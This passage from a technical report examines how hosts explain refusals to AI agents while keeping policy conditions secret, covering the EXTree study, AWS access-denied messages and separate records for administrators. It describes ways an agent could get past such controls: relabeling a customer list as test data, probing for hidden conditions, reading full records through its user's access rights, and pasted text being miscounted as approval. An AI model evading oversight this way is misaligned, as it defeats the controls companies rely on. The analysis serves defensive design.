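*EXTree* (Chowdary and Sural, 2026) presents a faster method and measures the drawbacks of secrecy. The system scores each attribute of a request by how hard it is to change. A suggestion's score is the sum of the scores for its changes, or infinite if any change would reveal a hidden condition. The system looks for the suggestion with the lowest score.

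In one example, the system denies access to a manager in human resources with medium clearance. The manager could gain access by moving to the finance department, at a cost of 50. If the condition about finance is confidential, the system instead suggests changing to low clearance, at a cost of 70.

Chowdary and Sural then took an artificial policy with 1,000 rules, hid a growing share of its conditions, and checked how often the system could still suggest anything.

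| Conditions visible | Refusals with a suggestion |
|---|---|
| 80% to 100% | 100% |
| 70% | 82% |
| 60% | 59% |
| 50% | 53% |
| 40% | 13% |
| 30% or less | 0% |

With a fifth of the conditions hidden, the system could always find another suggestion, though on average a slightly more demanding one. When more were hidden, it quickly ran out of suggestions, because they typically involved several changes and one hidden condition is enough to rule a suggestion out. The results might differ for a real policy, because companies don't hide conditions evenly across their rules.

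The test checked whether suggestions existed but did not measure how well the hidden conditions stayed secret. Someone who submits many slightly different requests might infer a hidden condition from where the suggestions change or stop, much as attackers worked out encrypted data from a server's answers about padding.

The costs in EXTree are based on the assumption that changes take real effort, since a manager can't move to finance just by claiming to work there. But an agent can relabel a customer list as test data in a moment. "Only test data may go in this folder" is a helpful explanation if the host checks the contents itself, but if the host trusts the label, the agent can use the explanation to get around the rule. A meta-policy for agents would therefore have to cover whether the agent could fake a requirement, as well as whether the requirement is secret. The Lean monitor described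 earlier avoids this problem by taking its facts from the company's database.

### A short message and a full record

A host can also give different explanations to different recipients. The agent receives a short message, while people with the right permissions can read the full record.

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, has a system of this kind. AWS's *DecodeAuthorizationMessage* gives the example of a user, Bob, who tries to stop a virtual server without permission. AWS refuses, and for some operations it also returns an encoded string. Bob can't read the string, but he can forward it to an administrator who has permission to have AWS decode it.

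The decoded message identifies Bob, the action and the server, and lists the circumstances that AWS considered. It also shows whether a rule prohibited the action or nobody had allowed it. An administrator needs to know which, because the fix may be to change a rule in the first case and to add a permission in the second. AWS encodes the message because it can contain privileged information that the requester shouldn't see.

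Only certain operations return these strings, but AWS has since made its ordinary error messages more informative. In 2021, AWS began including in them the type of policy that had denied access. An employee who was denied access could put this in a ticket to the security team, which then had fewer policies to search. In 2025, AWS extended its storage service's more detailed messages to requests from other accounts in the same organization. AWS's *Amazon S3 extends additional context for HTTP 403 Access Denied error messages* (2025) notes that the details also appear in the activity logs, where an auditor can find them.

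Since early 2026, AWS has been adding the identifier of the exact policy to access denied error messages when a rule explicitly prohibits an action (AWS, 2026). According to AWS's *Enhanced access denied error messages with policy ARNs*, the identifier appears only if the request comes from the same account or organization as the policy, and it doesn't include the policy's content. An administrator with permission to read the policy can look up the prohibition, remove it if it no longer applies, and have the employee try again. An administrator testing a new restriction can also use the identifier to confirm that the intended policy caused the refusal.

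An agent's host could copy this arrangement. After the refusal, it might give the agent a reference number and explain that company policy forbids sharing customer data with the vendor, but that the data's owner can approve exceptions. The full record would contain the exact call, the rule's wording, the monitor's reasons and the configuration in force.

An agent learns nothing about the rule from a random number that the host generates anew for each refusal. It can learn a little from a fixed identifier like the one AWS uses, because it can change the file or the destination and see whether the same policy still blocks the request.

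### Where the separation fails

The separation is useless if the agent can read the full record. Many coding agents work with their user's access rights, so they can decode AWS's messages if the user is allowed to. An agent with broad access to files might also find the review records that Codex keeps on the user's computer. The host has to give the agent a separate identity without access to the records, and block every tool that could read them, including the command line.

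People can also pass the reason for a refusal back to the agent. An engineer at the Japanese IT company Classmethod describes repairing an AWS application that lacked a permission. The engineer pasted the error message into a tool, which proposed the missing permission, and applied the fix with a single keystroke. The next run failed for lack of another permission, so the engineer pasted in that message too, without looking at the code. The engineer was entitled to grant these permissions, and they may all have been necessary. But someone who wants an agent to finish its task could just as easily paste a confidential reason into the conversation and ask the agent to fix the problem.

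Pasting the reason for a refusal into a message informs the agent, but auto mode's classifier could also wrongly count it as approval, because it checks the user's messages for consent and the pasted text describes the refused action. A host could reduce this risk by giving people an approval button for each refusal, so that they don't need to copy any text.

The short message can also leave out too much. In the experiments described earlier, knowing about the policy made agents less likely to take another route, and feedback helped them recover refused actions. An agent therefore needs to know at least that a policy stopped it, which result the policy forbids and what it may do next. The host can more safely withhold risk scores, the text patterns its rules match and the name of the blocked command. No controlled experiment has yet compared this partial explanation with a full one.

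Sometimes the agent needs the detail that the host withholds. If a classifier refuses the invented customer list because the names look real, an agent that knew this could point to the program that generated them. With only the short message, it has to wait for a person to read the record and correct the mistake. That may take a minute if the user is watching, but in an overnight session the task may stay blocked until morning.
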